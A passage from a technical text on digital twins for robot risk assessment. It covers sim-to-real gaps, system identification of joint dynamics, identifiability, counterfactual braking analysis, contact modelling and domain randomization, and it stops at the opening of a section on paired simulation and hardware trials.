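# Digital Twins and Counterfactual Risk Assessment for Robots

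## Simulation gaps, digital twins and counterfactual questions

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular robot and its surroundings, fitted to measurements of both. Engineers use twins to estimate, before a robot goes to work among people, how often it will fail and how much harm the failures will do. They run the robot's software in the twin many times, varying the robot's speed, its controller or the scene, and count collisions and dropped objects. The estimates depend on how closely the simulation matches the robot, and in some experiments it has not matched at all.

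In *DiffuDepGrasp*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, to pick up fruit and small blocks from a table. A policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. This one used the arm's joint angles and images from a depth camera, which records the distance to each point in view. In simulation, it grasped and lifted the object in 91.3% of attempts, with 100 attempts per object. On a real table, it failed all 20 attempts with each object.

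The arm, gripper and control rate were the same in both settings, but the real depth images had holes and noise that the clean simulated ones lacked. Two variations tie the failure to those flaws. Filling the holes in the real images without retraining the policy raised success on the six familiar objects from zero to 46.3%. Training a policy on simulated images with realistic holes, produced by a generative model that had learned from 80 recordings made with the actual camera, brought success to 97.5%. Adding ordinary random noise to the training images, a common remedy, left success in the real trials at zero. The real trials began from easier positions than the simulated ones, so the 97.5% is probably somewhat high, and the original policy scored zero despite the easier start.

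### Where the gap comes from

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and how it behaves on real hardware in the real world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, divide it in two. Their "reality gap" is the mismatch between the simulated and the real environment. Their "performance gap" belongs to a particular policy $\pi$: if $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average score on its task, the performance gap is

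$$|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|.$$

A simulator can be badly wrong about something a policy never relies on, and the policy will still transfer. In *SimRetract* (2026), a robot takes over a surgical retractor from a surgeon's hand. The paper reports that the full policy grasped the instrument in 94% of simulated presentations and 90% of real ones. Without a mask that picks out the instrument in the camera image, the figures were 88% and 22%. The gap grew from 4 points to 66 with no change to the simulator. In *HANDFUL* (2026), nine grasping policies averaged 94.7% in simulation with little spread, but their results on hardware varied widely. A single measurement of a simulator's error therefore does not apply to every policy.

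The mismatches themselves have a handful of recurring sources.

Motors are one. Simulators often treat a motor as a perfect source of torque, whereas a real one responds late and runs into limits of voltage, current and heat. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, trace the lag to the motor's electrical equation,

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \frac{1}{L}\left(v - Ri - k_e\omega\right), \qquad \tau = k_t i,$$

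where $v$ is the applied voltage, $i$ the current, $R$ the resistance, $L$ the inductance, $\omega$ the motor's speed and $\tau$ its torque, with $k_e$ and $k_t$ constants of the motor. Torque follows current, and current needs time to build up. The faster the motor already turns, the less voltage remains to drive it. A walking policy that has only met instant torque tends to issue commands that are too aggressive or badly timed.

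Contact and friction are harder still, because real surfaces deform, stick and slip, while fast simulators use point contacts and simplified friction laws. In the hardware trials of *ARMFUL* (2026), where a single arm hugs large objects to lift them, heavy smooth objects slipped out and a fabric box deformed around the arm. The rigid-body simulation captured neither effect well. Sometimes the physics is adequate but a parameter is wrong. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) describes a policy that put an object into a bin in nine of nine simulated episodes but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock away.

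Real sensor errors vary with distance, lighting, motion and surface, but many simulators add noise from the same bell-shaped distribution everywhere. Delays accumulate from perception through the policy's computation to the motors, as *Physical AI* (2026) describes for humanoid robots. Simulators usually give simulated people preset paths and a few basic reactions, but people in a real corridor do things that no simulated pedestrian did in training.

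### What counts as a digital twin

The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 from technology planning at NASA, where it meant a simulation that mirrors the life of one flying vehicle. Several definitions have appeared since. A committee of the US National Academies, in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), requires that data from the physical counterpart update the model and that the model inform decisions. An international standard, ISO/IEC's *Digital twin* (2023), specifies data connections that bring the physical and digital states together at "an appropriate rate of synchronization". A stricter scheme from manufacturing, described in *From Digital Twins to Digital Twin Prototypes* (2024), classifies systems by their automated data flow. A system with a one-way flow from object to simulation is a "digital shadow", and only one with flow in both directions is a twin.

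Roboticists mostly use a looser definition. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) deliberately does not distinguish digital shadows from digital twins, on the grounds that twins start as shadows with a human involved and gain control of the machine once people trust them. The looser definition suits risk assessment, where an engineer reads the simulated result and decides whether the robot may run. The National Academies' definition also allows a person to carry information from the twin back to the physical system. In this looser sense, a digital twin is a simulation of one robot and its setting, fitted to measurements of both and sometimes updated while the robot runs.

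A digital twin differs from a generic simulation because it represents one particular robot. Isaac Sim, MuJoCo and Gazebo are physics programs for building simulations of many robots. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2026) lists up to 50 ready-made robot models in Isaac Sim and more than 20 types of sensor, along with warehouses and other stock scenes. A stock model describes a make of arm, and it becomes part of a twin when someone measures an actual arm, with its worn gears and its own camera, and sets the model's parameters to match. The vision in the Franka experiment's clean simulation was generic, since nobody had fitted its depth images to the real camera.

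A digital cousin is a simulated scene that keeps the kind and use of the objects in a real scene but deliberately doesn't copy it exactly. Dai, Wong and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Automated Creation of Digital Cousins for Robust Policy Learning*. The cousin of a kitchen cabinet, for example, has a similar arrangement of handles and drawers but may differ in material or other details. A scene has one twin but can have any number of cousins. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *SimFoundry* and vary the objects, their layout and the task. Cousins can be better than a twin for training. In a real-world test by Dai and colleagues, policies trained on cousins succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 25% for policies trained on a twin, presumably because training on many cabinets made the policy less dependent on the details of one. A range of cousins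 also shows how sensitive a policy is to its surroundings, but estimating the risk at a particular site requires a simulation of that site.

Learned video models do without explicit physics. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's team further trained Veo 2, a video generation model, on recordings of robots. Given the opening images from four cameras and a sequence of intended arm poses, the model generates the frames that should follow. The policy acts on those frames as if they came from real cameras, and people judge whether the task succeeded. Engineers don't have to model every object, and they can create a new scene by editing a photograph. But the model has no friction coefficient or mass to look up, so nobody can make the changes a risk assessor would want, such as setting the friction to a measured value or lowering it by a tenth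 and rerunning the simulation. Such models can also hallucinate events that violate physics, which the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) lists among the main obstacles to trusting them.

Twins also differ in how often engineers update them. Engineers may calibrate a twin only once, at design time, by adjusting the simulation's parameters until its output matches measurements. The twin then becomes less accurate as gears wear, motors heat up and people move the furniture. They can instead feed it new data during operation, either continuously or at intervals. An airline, for example, might update an engine's twin after each flight.

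Sun, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning*, built a continuously updated twin for a small arm that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. A depth camera locates the target and obstacles and sends their positions to the simulation. The virtual arm runs one episode ahead of the real one, giving a preview of one or two seconds, and the real arm receives the joint commands only if the preview ends without a collision. If the preview fails, training resumes in the twin, with a human operator demonstrating the task. The camera updates only the layout of the table, so the twin would not reflect a change in joint friction or motor strength unless another sensor detected it. For any "updated" twin, it is therefore worth checking which quantities the updates cover.

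### Operating conditions and risk

An operational design domain is the set of places and conditions in which an automated system is intended to work. For a delivery robot, this might be the pavements of one town, by day, below a certain speed. A situation is out-of-distribution if it is unlike those used to train the policy or calibrate the twin. DeepMind's team deliberately created such situations. In one test, they edited a pink brush, which was absent from the policy's training data, into a picture of a table and instructed the robot to put the brush in a bowl. In the generated video, the arm reached for a banana instead.

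A robot's operational design domain may differ from the range of conditions covered by its twin's data. For example, a delivery robot's domain may include rain, which is out-of-distribution for a twin whose friction values all come from dry paving. The policy may still work well in the wet if its training covered slippery ground, but no wet-surface measurements support the twin's estimate of its performance.

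Risk is the probability of each harm weighted by its severity. If $s_h$ is the severity of harm $h$, and $x$ runs over the situations the robot meets, the risk of running policy $\pi$ is

$$R(\pi) = \sum_h s_h \sum_x P(x)\,P(h \mid x, \pi).$$

A twin helps to estimate one of the three factors, $P(h \mid x, \pi)$, the chance of the harm once the situation has arisen. How often the situation arises, $P(x)$, has to come from records of the site or the road, and people have to judge the severities. Rare harms can dominate the sum. For example, a bruise once in 1,000 hours with severity 1 contributes 0.001 per hour, while a fracture once in 100,000 hours with severity 200 contributes 0.002. A twin that is accurate about everyday bumps may therefore be little help in estimating the larger part of the risk.

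### Three questions about one braking manoeuvre

Suppose a delivery vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and a pedestrian steps into its path 12 metres ahead. The controller takes 0.5 seconds to detect her and apply the brakes, and the vehicle covers 5 metres in that time. It then slows at a rate $a$ that depends on the road, and needs a further $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic short.)

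An engineer may ask what will happen. To find out, she runs the present controller in the twin over the mix of roads and pedestrians that the vehicle will meet. On a dry road, with $a = 8$ metres per second squared, the vehicle stops 0.75 metres short of the pedestrian. On a typical wet road, with $a = 5.5$, it hits the pedestrian at 4.8 metres per second. The answer is a frequency that depends on how often it rains. With enough logged trips, she could get it by counting, without simulation.

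She may instead ask what would happen if she changed the controller to cut the delay to 0.2 seconds. Logs of the old controller don't show this, and comparisons within them can mislead. Vehicles brake hard mostly when they are already in danger, so hard braking and collisions occur together in the logs even though braking prevents collisions. She has to change the delay in the twin and keep the mix of situations the same. With the shorter delay, the vehicle stops in time on both roads.

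After an accident, the narrower question is what would have happened in this crash if the delay had been 0.2 seconds. The average over wet and dry roads no longer answers it, because the crash happened on one road on one day, and the record contains evidence about both. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a procedure for answering such questions, with three steps he called abduction, action and prediction.

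1. Infer the hidden circumstances from the record. The log shows an impact at 6 metres per second after 7 metres of braking, which gives $a = (10^2 - 6^2)/(2 \times 7) \approx 4.6$. The road was slicker than a typical wet one.
2. Change one thing. Set the delay to 0.2 seconds and keep the inferred road, the speed and the pedestrian's step as they were.
3. Run the model forward. The vehicle now has 10 metres in which to brake and needs 10.9. It still hits her, at 2.9 metres per second.

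| Road | Delay of 0.5 s | Delay of 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Dry ($a = 8$) | stops 0.75 m short | stops 3.75 m short |
| Typical wet ($a = 5.5$) | hits at 4.8 m/s | stops 0.9 m short |
| This crash ($a \approx 4.6$) | hit at 6 m/s (recorded) | would have hit at 2.9 m/s |

The faster controller is better on every road in the table, but it would not have prevented this collision. An investigator who skipped the inference and reran the scene on a typical wet road would have reached the opposite conclusion.

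Engineers use the term "counterfactual simulation" for both of the last two questions, since both involve rerunning a recorded or imagined situation with one thing changed and the rest held fixed. Only the crash question needs the inference from the record, and that inference can easily go wrong because different conditions can produce the same record. For example, a longer delay on a better road would have produced the same impact speed. This and other ambiguities limit what anyone can claim about a single event.

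Different kinds of evidence test different parts of a digital twin's answer to a counterfactual question. Bench measurements check the twin's components against the hardware, one motor or surface at a time. Paired trials run the same policy from the same starting situation in the twin and on the real robot to check predicted success rates, and statistical methods determine how many real trials are needed alongside the simulated ones. Theory identifies which claims about past events any data could support. Replays of recorded drives and reconstructed crashes test a changed controller in real events, while searches through generated scenarios find rare failures, provided the simulator can produce them. Trials with unexpected loads, pushes or surfaces test a policy where the twin's calibration no longer holds. Records from deployed fleets show how much harm robots have actually done, including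 kinds of harm nobody had thought to simulate.

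## Bench measurements: building a twin and fitting it to the hardware

The braking example took the vehicle's delay and deceleration as given. On a real robot, engineers have to measure such numbers, and a four-legged robot with twelve joints needs about fifty for its joints alone. To build a twin, they usually scan the geometry first, then match the cameras and control software, fit the dynamics of the joints, set the contact parameters and finally match the look of the scene. Early mistakes carry over into later steps. If the model has the wrong mass for a thigh, the search for joint parameters will distort the joint's inertia to compensate, and the fit will still look good.

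### Geometry, cameras and control software

A manufacturer's model file describes an ideal arm, but real links are slightly longer or shorter than drawn, and the errors add up towards the gripper. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model of their UR7e industrial arm from that unit's factory calibration file. Without this step, the simulated gripper was consistently out of place, and performance on precise tasks such as inserting a peg was worse.

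They also deliberately made the model differ from the real arm. They halved the range of the wrist joints and put an enlarged, invisible collision shape around the wrist camera, so that the policy would learn to keep clear of objects. These changes make sense for training, but collision counts from the same model would include some near misses, so a model built for training needs checking before anyone uses it to estimate risk.

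A twin of a door or drawer must model how the object moves as well as its shape. *ArtiTwinSplat* (Mishra, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs such objects from video with depth, without design drawings. It tracks motion in the video to identify which parts move and the hinge or slide each one moves on.

A simulated camera must match the real one's focal length, optical centre and position relative to the robot. Engineers find the position by hand-eye calibration, which compares the camera's view with the robot's known poses. The policy often receives a cropped and shrunken image, so the simulated camera must be adjusted to match. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) makes this correction with a matrix product, $K_{\text{sim}} = A K_{\text{real}}$, where $K_{\text{real}}$ holds the measured focal lengths and optical centre in pixels and $A$ describes the crop and the change of size. Halving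 the image's width and height halves the focal lengths in pixels.

A controller sits between the policy and the motors. On the UR7e, the policy issued a new target for the gripper ten times a second, and the controller turned it into joint torques 500 times a second. Yin and colleagues wrote the same controller with the same gains for the simulation and the hardware. They still had to check details such as the simulator's default of computing the relation between joint speeds and link speeds at each link's centre of mass, which can differ from what a real controller does.

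### One joint and its unknowns

With geometry and control matched, what remains is how each joint responds to a command. Roboticists call the fitting of these dynamics system identification. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, give a compact version that they named PACE and used on more than ten robots. For a single joint, up to the motor's torque limit, their model amounts to

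$$I\ddot q + d\,\dot q + \tau_c\,\mathrm{sign}(\dot q) = P\big(\hat q(t-T) - q + b\big) - D\,\dot q .$$

The right side describes the controller, which pulls the joint angle $q$ towards the commanded angle $\hat q$ with stiffness $P$ and damps the motion with gain $D$. The command arrives after a delay $T$, and the angle sensor has a constant offset $b$. The left side describes the mechanism, with inertia $I$, viscous friction $d$, which grows with speed, and dry friction $\tau_c$, which opposes the motion with the same torque at any speed. Much of $I$ usually comes from the motor's rotor, whose inertia at the joint grows with the square of the gear ratio, so a 210:1 gearbox multiplies that inertia by 44,100.

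Engineers set the gains $P$ and $D$, so these are known. The unknowns are $I$, $d$, $\tau_c$ and $b$ for each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. That makes $4n+1$ unknowns for $n$ joints, or 49 for a quadruped with twelve joints.

To find them, Bjelonic and colleagues hang the robot up so that its legs swing freely and command a chirp, a sine wave whose frequency climbs steadily:

$$\hat q(t) = A\sin\!\left(2\pi\Big(f_0 t + \frac{f_1-f_0}{2T_s}\,t^2\Big)\right).$$

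Here $A$ is the amplitude and the frequency rises from $f_0$ to $f_1$ over $T_s$ seconds. Their recordings typically lasted 20 to 40 seconds and ran from 0.1 to at most 10 hertz. The legs have to stay off the ground because the floor would exert unmeasured forces on them. With the feet planted, the joints would also move the whole body, whose inertia is 10 to 100 times that of the leg and its motor.

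A sweep is useful because the unknowns show up at different frequencies. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, drove a leg motor with a mixture of frequencies from 0.1 to 100 hertz and fitted the ratio of its speed to its torque,

$$G(j\omega) = \frac{e^{-j\omega T}}{I j\omega + d}.$$

The fit gave an inertia of 0.0162 kg·m², a damping of 0.0972 N·m·s/rad and a delay of 3 milliseconds. With those values, damping limits the motor's speed at frequencies below about 1 hertz, and inertia limits it at higher frequencies. The delay shifts the response in time without changing its size, which adds a phase lag of 1 degree at 1 hertz and 11 degrees at 10 hertz. Dry friction has to be measured by comparing movements at different speeds instead, because its torque does not change with speed. *PyRUA-Dex* (2026) therefore used recordings at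 10, 50 and 150 degrees per second for the joints of a robot hand.

High controller gains make the sweep harder because they raise the joint's natural frequency. The joint behaves like a mass on a spring of stiffness $P$, with a natural frequency of $\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{P/I}$, and its inertia shows most clearly near and above that frequency. At $I = 0.0165$ kg·m², the natural frequency is 9.6 hertz with a gain of 60 N·m/rad and almost 20 hertz with a gain of 250. A robot hanging from a frame cannot safely shake that fast. The 53-kilogram quadruped ANYmal could be shaken safely only up to 2 hertz, so Bjelonic and colleagues keep the gains low.

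### Searching for the values

The engineer then replays the recorded commands in the simulation and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the simulated angles follow the real ones. The usual measure of disagreement is the mean squared error over the $K$ samples,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert q_k^{\text{real}} - q_k^{\text{sim}}(\theta)\right\rVert^2 .$$

Most simulators return a trajectory but no derivatives, so $L$ can't be minimised by ordinary gradient descent. The usual alternative is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws a batch of candidate parameter sets from a normal distribution, simulates each one, and ranks them by $L$. It then moves the mean of the distribution towards the best candidates, widens the distribution along the directions in which they lay, and draws again. Bjelonic and colleagues simulate 4,096 candidates at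 once on a single graphics card, and fitting one robot takes 10 to 24 hours.

A differentiable simulator also computes how $L$ changes with each parameter, so ordinary gradient descent can fit the parameters. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, compared gradient descent with an evolutionary search on one highly geared motor. With three parameters to fit, both reached an error of 8.73 milliradians in about a minute and a half. Gradient descent has an advantage with large models, such as the neural network of some 1,200 parameters that they also fitted, for which they consider evolutionary search impractical.

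The choice of error measure matters as much as the search. A one-degree error at the shoulder moves the hand of an outstretched 0.8-metre arm by 14 millimetres, while the same error in the last wrist joint hardly moves it. *SimVLA* (2026) therefore includes errors in the gripper's position and rotation in its fit, as well as errors in the joint angles.

### Identifiability

A search always returns numbers, whether or not the recording could determine them. Take a block that slides across a table and comes to rest. Friction is the only horizontal force, so

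$$m\ddot x = -\mu m g \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ddot x = -\mu g, \qquad s = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

The mass $m$ cancels, so a block that starts at 2 metres per second and stops after 0.68 metres has a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.3 whether it weighs a hundred grams or ten kilograms. Researchers would say that friction is identifiable from this experiment but mass is not.

A slow push with a force gauge can't separate mass from friction. The force needed to keep the block creeping along is $\mu m g$, which gives only their product. *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties* (2020) describes this case for robots that push objects: the fitted product is close to the true value and predicts further slow pushes well, but the separate values can be very far off. Doing both experiments solves this, since the slide gives $\mu$ and the push then gives $m$.

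A twin with the wrong mass for an object can still accurately predict more slides of the same sort, but not what happens when the robot bumps into the object. The plastic bin in *SO-101 Bench*, for example, is far lighter in reality than in the simulation.

The joint equation has the same problem, because multiplying $I$, $d$, $\tau_c$, $P$ and $D$ by any common factor leaves the motion unchanged. Fitting the controller gains together with the mechanical parameters can therefore give infinitely many answers, so Bjelonic and colleagues leave the gains out of the fit. Kovalev and colleagues did fit the gains along with the inertia, and 25 searches from different starting points agreed to within about one per cent. This is probably because their motor was moving known loads, and a known weight fixes the scale. Such agreement shows that the data determine one answer within the chosen model, but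 it isn't evidence that the model is right.

Better sensors help too. *System Identification under Constraints and Disturbance* (2026) notes that without torque sensing, only the combined effect of friction and limb inertia can be observed. It adds measurements of input power and energy loss to separate the two. A more cautious approach is to fit fewer parameters. *X2Real* (2026) adjusts only the controller gains of its simulated arm, advises against simultaneously fitting quantities whose effects are hard to separate, and uses different recordings for the parameter search, model selection and final test.

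### Choosing motions that reveal more

Fisher information measures how much a planned motion will reveal before anyone runs it. If $f_t$ is the simulated next state at step $t$ and the measurement noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then approximately

$$F(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial \theta}\left(\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta) \succeq F(\theta)^{-1}.$$

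The second expression is the Cramér–Rao bound. No unbiased estimate $\hat\theta$ can have a smaller spread than the inverse of $F$. If changing a parameter hardly changes the motion, the derivative of the motion with respect to that parameter is close to zero and the bound is very large. The derivative is exactly zero for the mass of the sliding block, so a longer recording would not help estimate it.

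The precision of a friction coefficient $\mu$ estimated from stopping distance depends strongly on the launch speed $v$, because the distance changes with $\mu$ at a rate of $v^2/(2\mu^2 g)$. If the tape measure is accurate to 5 millimetres and $\mu$ is 0.3, a launch at 1 metre per second gives $\mu$ to within about 0.009, and a launch at 2 metres per second gives it to within about 0.002. Information scales as the inverse square of the error, so doubling the speed gives sixteen times as much information about $\mu$.

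In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a Unitree Go2 robot dog with a 4.7-kilogram load strapped to it. They estimated the body's mass, centre of mass and inertia, and how the motors weaken at high torque. They first recorded motions designed by hand or produced by existing walking policies, and fitted the parameters with CMA-ES. They then looked for more informative motions by minimising the trace of $F^{-1}$, the sum of the bounds on the variances.

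A policy that is free to seek information can behave erratically and might wreck the robot, so the search chose only the commands, such as speed and gait, for a walking policy that already worked. $F$ depends on the true parameters, which were still unknown, so the team used the estimates from the first stage. The chosen commands made the dog move faster and use more strenuous gaits such as pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together.

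The team then drove the dog by hand for a minute and compared the recording with simulated predictions over clips of about a second and a half. The error in the body's position was 13% lower than the uncalibrated model's after the first stage and 33% lower after the second. The choice of commands in the second stage contributed to the improvement, not just the extra data. The policy produced using the chosen commands missed its jump distance by 3.6 centimetres, while the one produced using random commands missed by more. On the G1, a humanoid, the team ran only the first stage, because humanoids have more joints and a fall is more dangerous.

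### How close the fits come

The strictest test compares a fitted value with an independently known one. Bjelonic and colleagues bolted a single hip motor to a frame and attached a weight at measured distances from the shaft. The fitted inertia was within 2% of the calculated value for the bare motor, 6% with the mounting bracket and 15% with the weight added. When they switched on the manufacturer's friction compensation, every fitted inertia rose by the same amount. A twin is therefore valid only for the firmware settings used during fitting.

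On the complete robot, the fitted inertia of one hip joint was about four times the value expected from the bench motor. The paper attributes most of the excess to the design drawings, which understated the inertia of the thigh, and to the compensation software. The fitted value still reproduced the motion well, including at controller gains that the search had not used, but it was no longer a measurement of the motor because it included errors from elsewhere in the model. This complicates the common shortcut of testing one actuator and copying the result to the others. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), for example, takes the parameters for all 16 servos in the hand from a bench test of one servo swinging a pendulum.

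Some errors come from the model's structure and can't be fixed by tuning parameters. Hong and colleagues studied a leg whose knee motor is mounted at the hip and drives the shank through a linkage. When the hip swings, the knee motor must turn too, so the hip joint carries the inertia of both motors, $J_1 + J_2$. Simulators usually treat the leg as a simple chain and give each joint only its own motor's inertia. Adding the missing terms and the linkage's measured inertia raised the hip's effective inertia by 76%.

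They tested the models with the leg off the ground, using a chirp up to 25 hertz. Correcting the simulation reduced the position error from 0.0271 to 0.0073 radians at the hip and from 0.0353 to 0.0046 at the knee, or from roughly two degrees to less than half a degree. The torque error fell from 3.58 to 0.90 N·m at the hip and from 4.86 to 0.61 N·m at the knee. The uncorrected simulation already used the same carefully measured motor inertia, damping and delay, so those measurements alone had not been enough to reach this accuracy.

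Yin and colleagues used the PACE method to fit joint friction, rotor inertia and delay on the UR7e. The fit reduced the error on chirp motions from about 7 degrees, with these parameters set to zero, to under 2 degrees. A 2-degree error at the shoulder moves the end of a 0.8-metre arm by 28 millimetres. The fit was good enough for pushing a peg into a hole, but flipping a drawer over often failed, which they attributed to small remaining control errors.

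Kovalev and colleagues fitted their models without torque sensors, using only joint angles and speeds from the encoders that nearly every robot has. On recordings kept out of the fit, their three-parameter model was off by 8.73 milliradians on average and their neural network by 7.54. A rival network trained on torque measurements from a motor test stand was off by 14.20. The test stand had mostly run the motor at constant speed, where inertia has no effect, so its data contained little about starting and stopping. When they let the simulated torque take any value at every instant, the same simulator's error fell to 2.86 milliradians, so most of the three-parameter model's error is due to its simple form.

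In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted models of two seven-joint arms, then tested the models on a 33-second recording they had not used in the fit, in which a person controlled the arms remotely. Across the joints, position errors ranged from 0.006 to 0.035 radians and torque errors from 0.7 to 4.0 N·m. The paper rightly reports the two separately, because a stiff controller can hold a joint near its target even when the model's torques are wrong.

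### Contact and appearance

Contact is the least measured part of most twins. An engineer has to choose a collision shape, a friction coefficient and a stiffness for each pair of surfaces, and a time step short enough to catch brief impacts. For threaded parts, Yin and colleagues used 120 steps per simulated second and signed distance fields, which preserve fine shapes by storing the distance to the object's surface at every point in space. A robot can also estimate friction while it operates. *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain* (2025) does this by gradient descent on the squared error of the predicted next state. But in many twins the contact values are guesses. *PyRUA-Dex*, for example, treats friction inside the finger joints carefully but leaves contact stiffness unidentified and the scale of the fingertip forces uncalibrated.

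Contact values also depend on the physics program. Yang and colleagues fitted objects in MuJoCo, which lets surfaces sink into each other slightly. In PhysX, which treats contacts as hard, they had to adapt the contact and damping settings before the simulation again completed three of the recorded tasks. Engineers therefore can't simply copy an object's friction or stiffness settings from one twin to another.

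Gaussian splatting reproduces the look of a scene from photographs, which used to require modelling every surface by hand as a textured mesh of triangles. As *GaussTwin* (2026) describes it, the method represents a scene as many fuzzy ellipsoids, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. To draw the view from a given camera, the computer projects the ellipsoids onto the image, sorts them by depth and blends them. An optimiser adjusts the ellipsoids until the drawn views match the photographs.

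A scene reconstructed from Gaussian splats can look like a photograph but have no solid surfaces. *DREAM* (2026) builds a twin from a short video of the workspace, but its physics covers only a ground plane, the robot and the movable objects. Everything else is a visual backdrop, so a simulated arm could swing through a shelf on the back wall without registering a collision. This hardly matters for generating training images, but estimating risk requires solid geometry. *A high-fidelity digital twin for robotic manipulation based on 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) adds it by converting the splats into collision shapes. Splats also lack masses and friction coefficients.

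### Calibration compared with domain randomization

Instead of measuring a parameter, an engineer can vary it through domain randomization, which means training a policy across many random variations of a simulation so that the policy tolerates errors in any one of them. This needs no test rig, but someone has to choose the ranges, and, as Kovalev and colleagues note, the real robot may lie outside them. Wide ranges also tend to make policies overcautious.

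The Go2 and G1 study compared the two approaches on hardware. This table shows the task errors, with the policy trained on the uncalibrated model scoring 1.00. Lower is better.

| Task | Wide randomization | Calibrated | Calibrated with chosen motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, forward jump | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Go2, turning jump | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Go2, following speed commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
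| Go2, following tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| G1, following speed commands | 1.10 | 0.87 | not run |

Wide randomization worsened performance on four of the five tasks. It did beat the first-stage calibration at tilting, probably because the early recordings contained little tilting and so constrained the relevant parameters poorly. Hong and colleagues got a similar result when their quadruped walked in circles. Varying leg masses by 30% and inertias by 50% widened the gap in speed between simulation and robot from 17.3% to 21.5%. Correcting the leg model narrowed the gap to 9.9% by adding a missing connection between hip and knee, which randomly scaling separate parameters could not do.

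Most teams calibrate first, then randomize parameters to cover the remaining uncertainty. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) varies the robot's parameters around their nominal values and varies the objects' parameters over a larger range. Yin and colleagues varied the fitted joint friction, rotor inertia and damping by 20% either way. Bjelonic and colleagues kept the joint dynamics fixed and varied only the terrain, the ground friction and random pushes. Their robots walked on the first attempt. ANYmal fell into its safety harness when it ran a policy trained in an unfitted model.

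The two are not interchangeable for estimating risk. Suppose a policy drops its load whenever the gripper's friction coefficient is below 0.4, and the simulation draws the coefficient uniformly between 0.3 and 1.2, the range that Yin and colleagues used in training. The policy will fail in about 11% of the simulated runs, but that figure depends on the chosen range. The real gripper has one friction coefficient on a given day, so the policy will drop the load either nearly always or nearly never. A failure rate from varied simulations is meaningful only if the variation matches either the uncertainty of a measurement or real differences among grippers and objects.

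### What a good fit leaves untested

A recording can validate a twin only for the motions it contains. In simulation, a running policy for ANYmal reached about 4 metres per second, but on hardware it peaked near 3. The joints had not changed, but the battery could not deliver more than 32 amperes. The joint equation does not include this limit, and gentle swinging in the air would never reach it. Hong and colleagues list other effects that their model omits: gear backlash, flexing parts, foot deformation, and friction that does not follow the simple law.

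The fitted model also leaves out temperature and age. PACE uses about 20 seconds of data and assumes that temperature has little effect during that time. Working robots run for hours, and Bjelonic and colleagues list heat and ageing among the factors that shift the fitted values. Bao and colleagues note that wear and moisture also change surface friction. Repeating the bench test helps, and some twins, such as *GaussTwin*, use camera images to correct themselves while the robot runs.

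A simulation can also match a robot's motion while getting the forces wrong. Hong and colleagues had their quadruped rock back and forth with one foot on a force plate. In every version of the simulation, the rocking speed matched the hardware to within 5% of its range, but the error in the force under the foot was 27.1 newtons with the uncorrected leg model and about 10 with the corrected ones. Injuries depend on force, so a twin checked only against joint angles may correctly predict a collision but get its severity wrong.

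Bench tests in the air avoid contact by design. This seems to matter little for walking, but it often causes problems when a robot handles objects. Yin and colleagues found that some tricks their policy had learned, such as turning a peg by pressing it against the back of the hole, often failed on the real arm because of small differences in contact.

In *RoboPSer*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained robot hands to spin a pen between the fingers. They fitted the simulator's actuators and delays, set the contact parameters separately for each task from replayed recordings, and added a learned correction for the finger joints. The correction reduced joint error by 17.4% when the hand was empty, but by only 0.8% when it held a pen. Policies from this calibrated simulator failed all 50 attempts at each of the ten spinning tasks.

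## Paired trials: the same robot policies in the twin and on hardware

Careful fitting doesn't guarantee that a policy will work on the hardware, as the pen-spinning trials showed. Engineers therefore also run paired trials, in which they test the same policy many times in the twin and on the robot and compare the success rates. These trials directly test the twin's main prediction, which is how often a policy will succeed. The approach goes back to SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes published in 2024.

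### Matching the two worlds

Testing one policy on one task gives a single pair of success rates, one from the twin and one from the real robot. Most studies test several policies, or several checkpoints (copies of one neural network saved at different stages of training), because developers mainly want to know whether the policy that performs best in the twin also performs best on the real robot.

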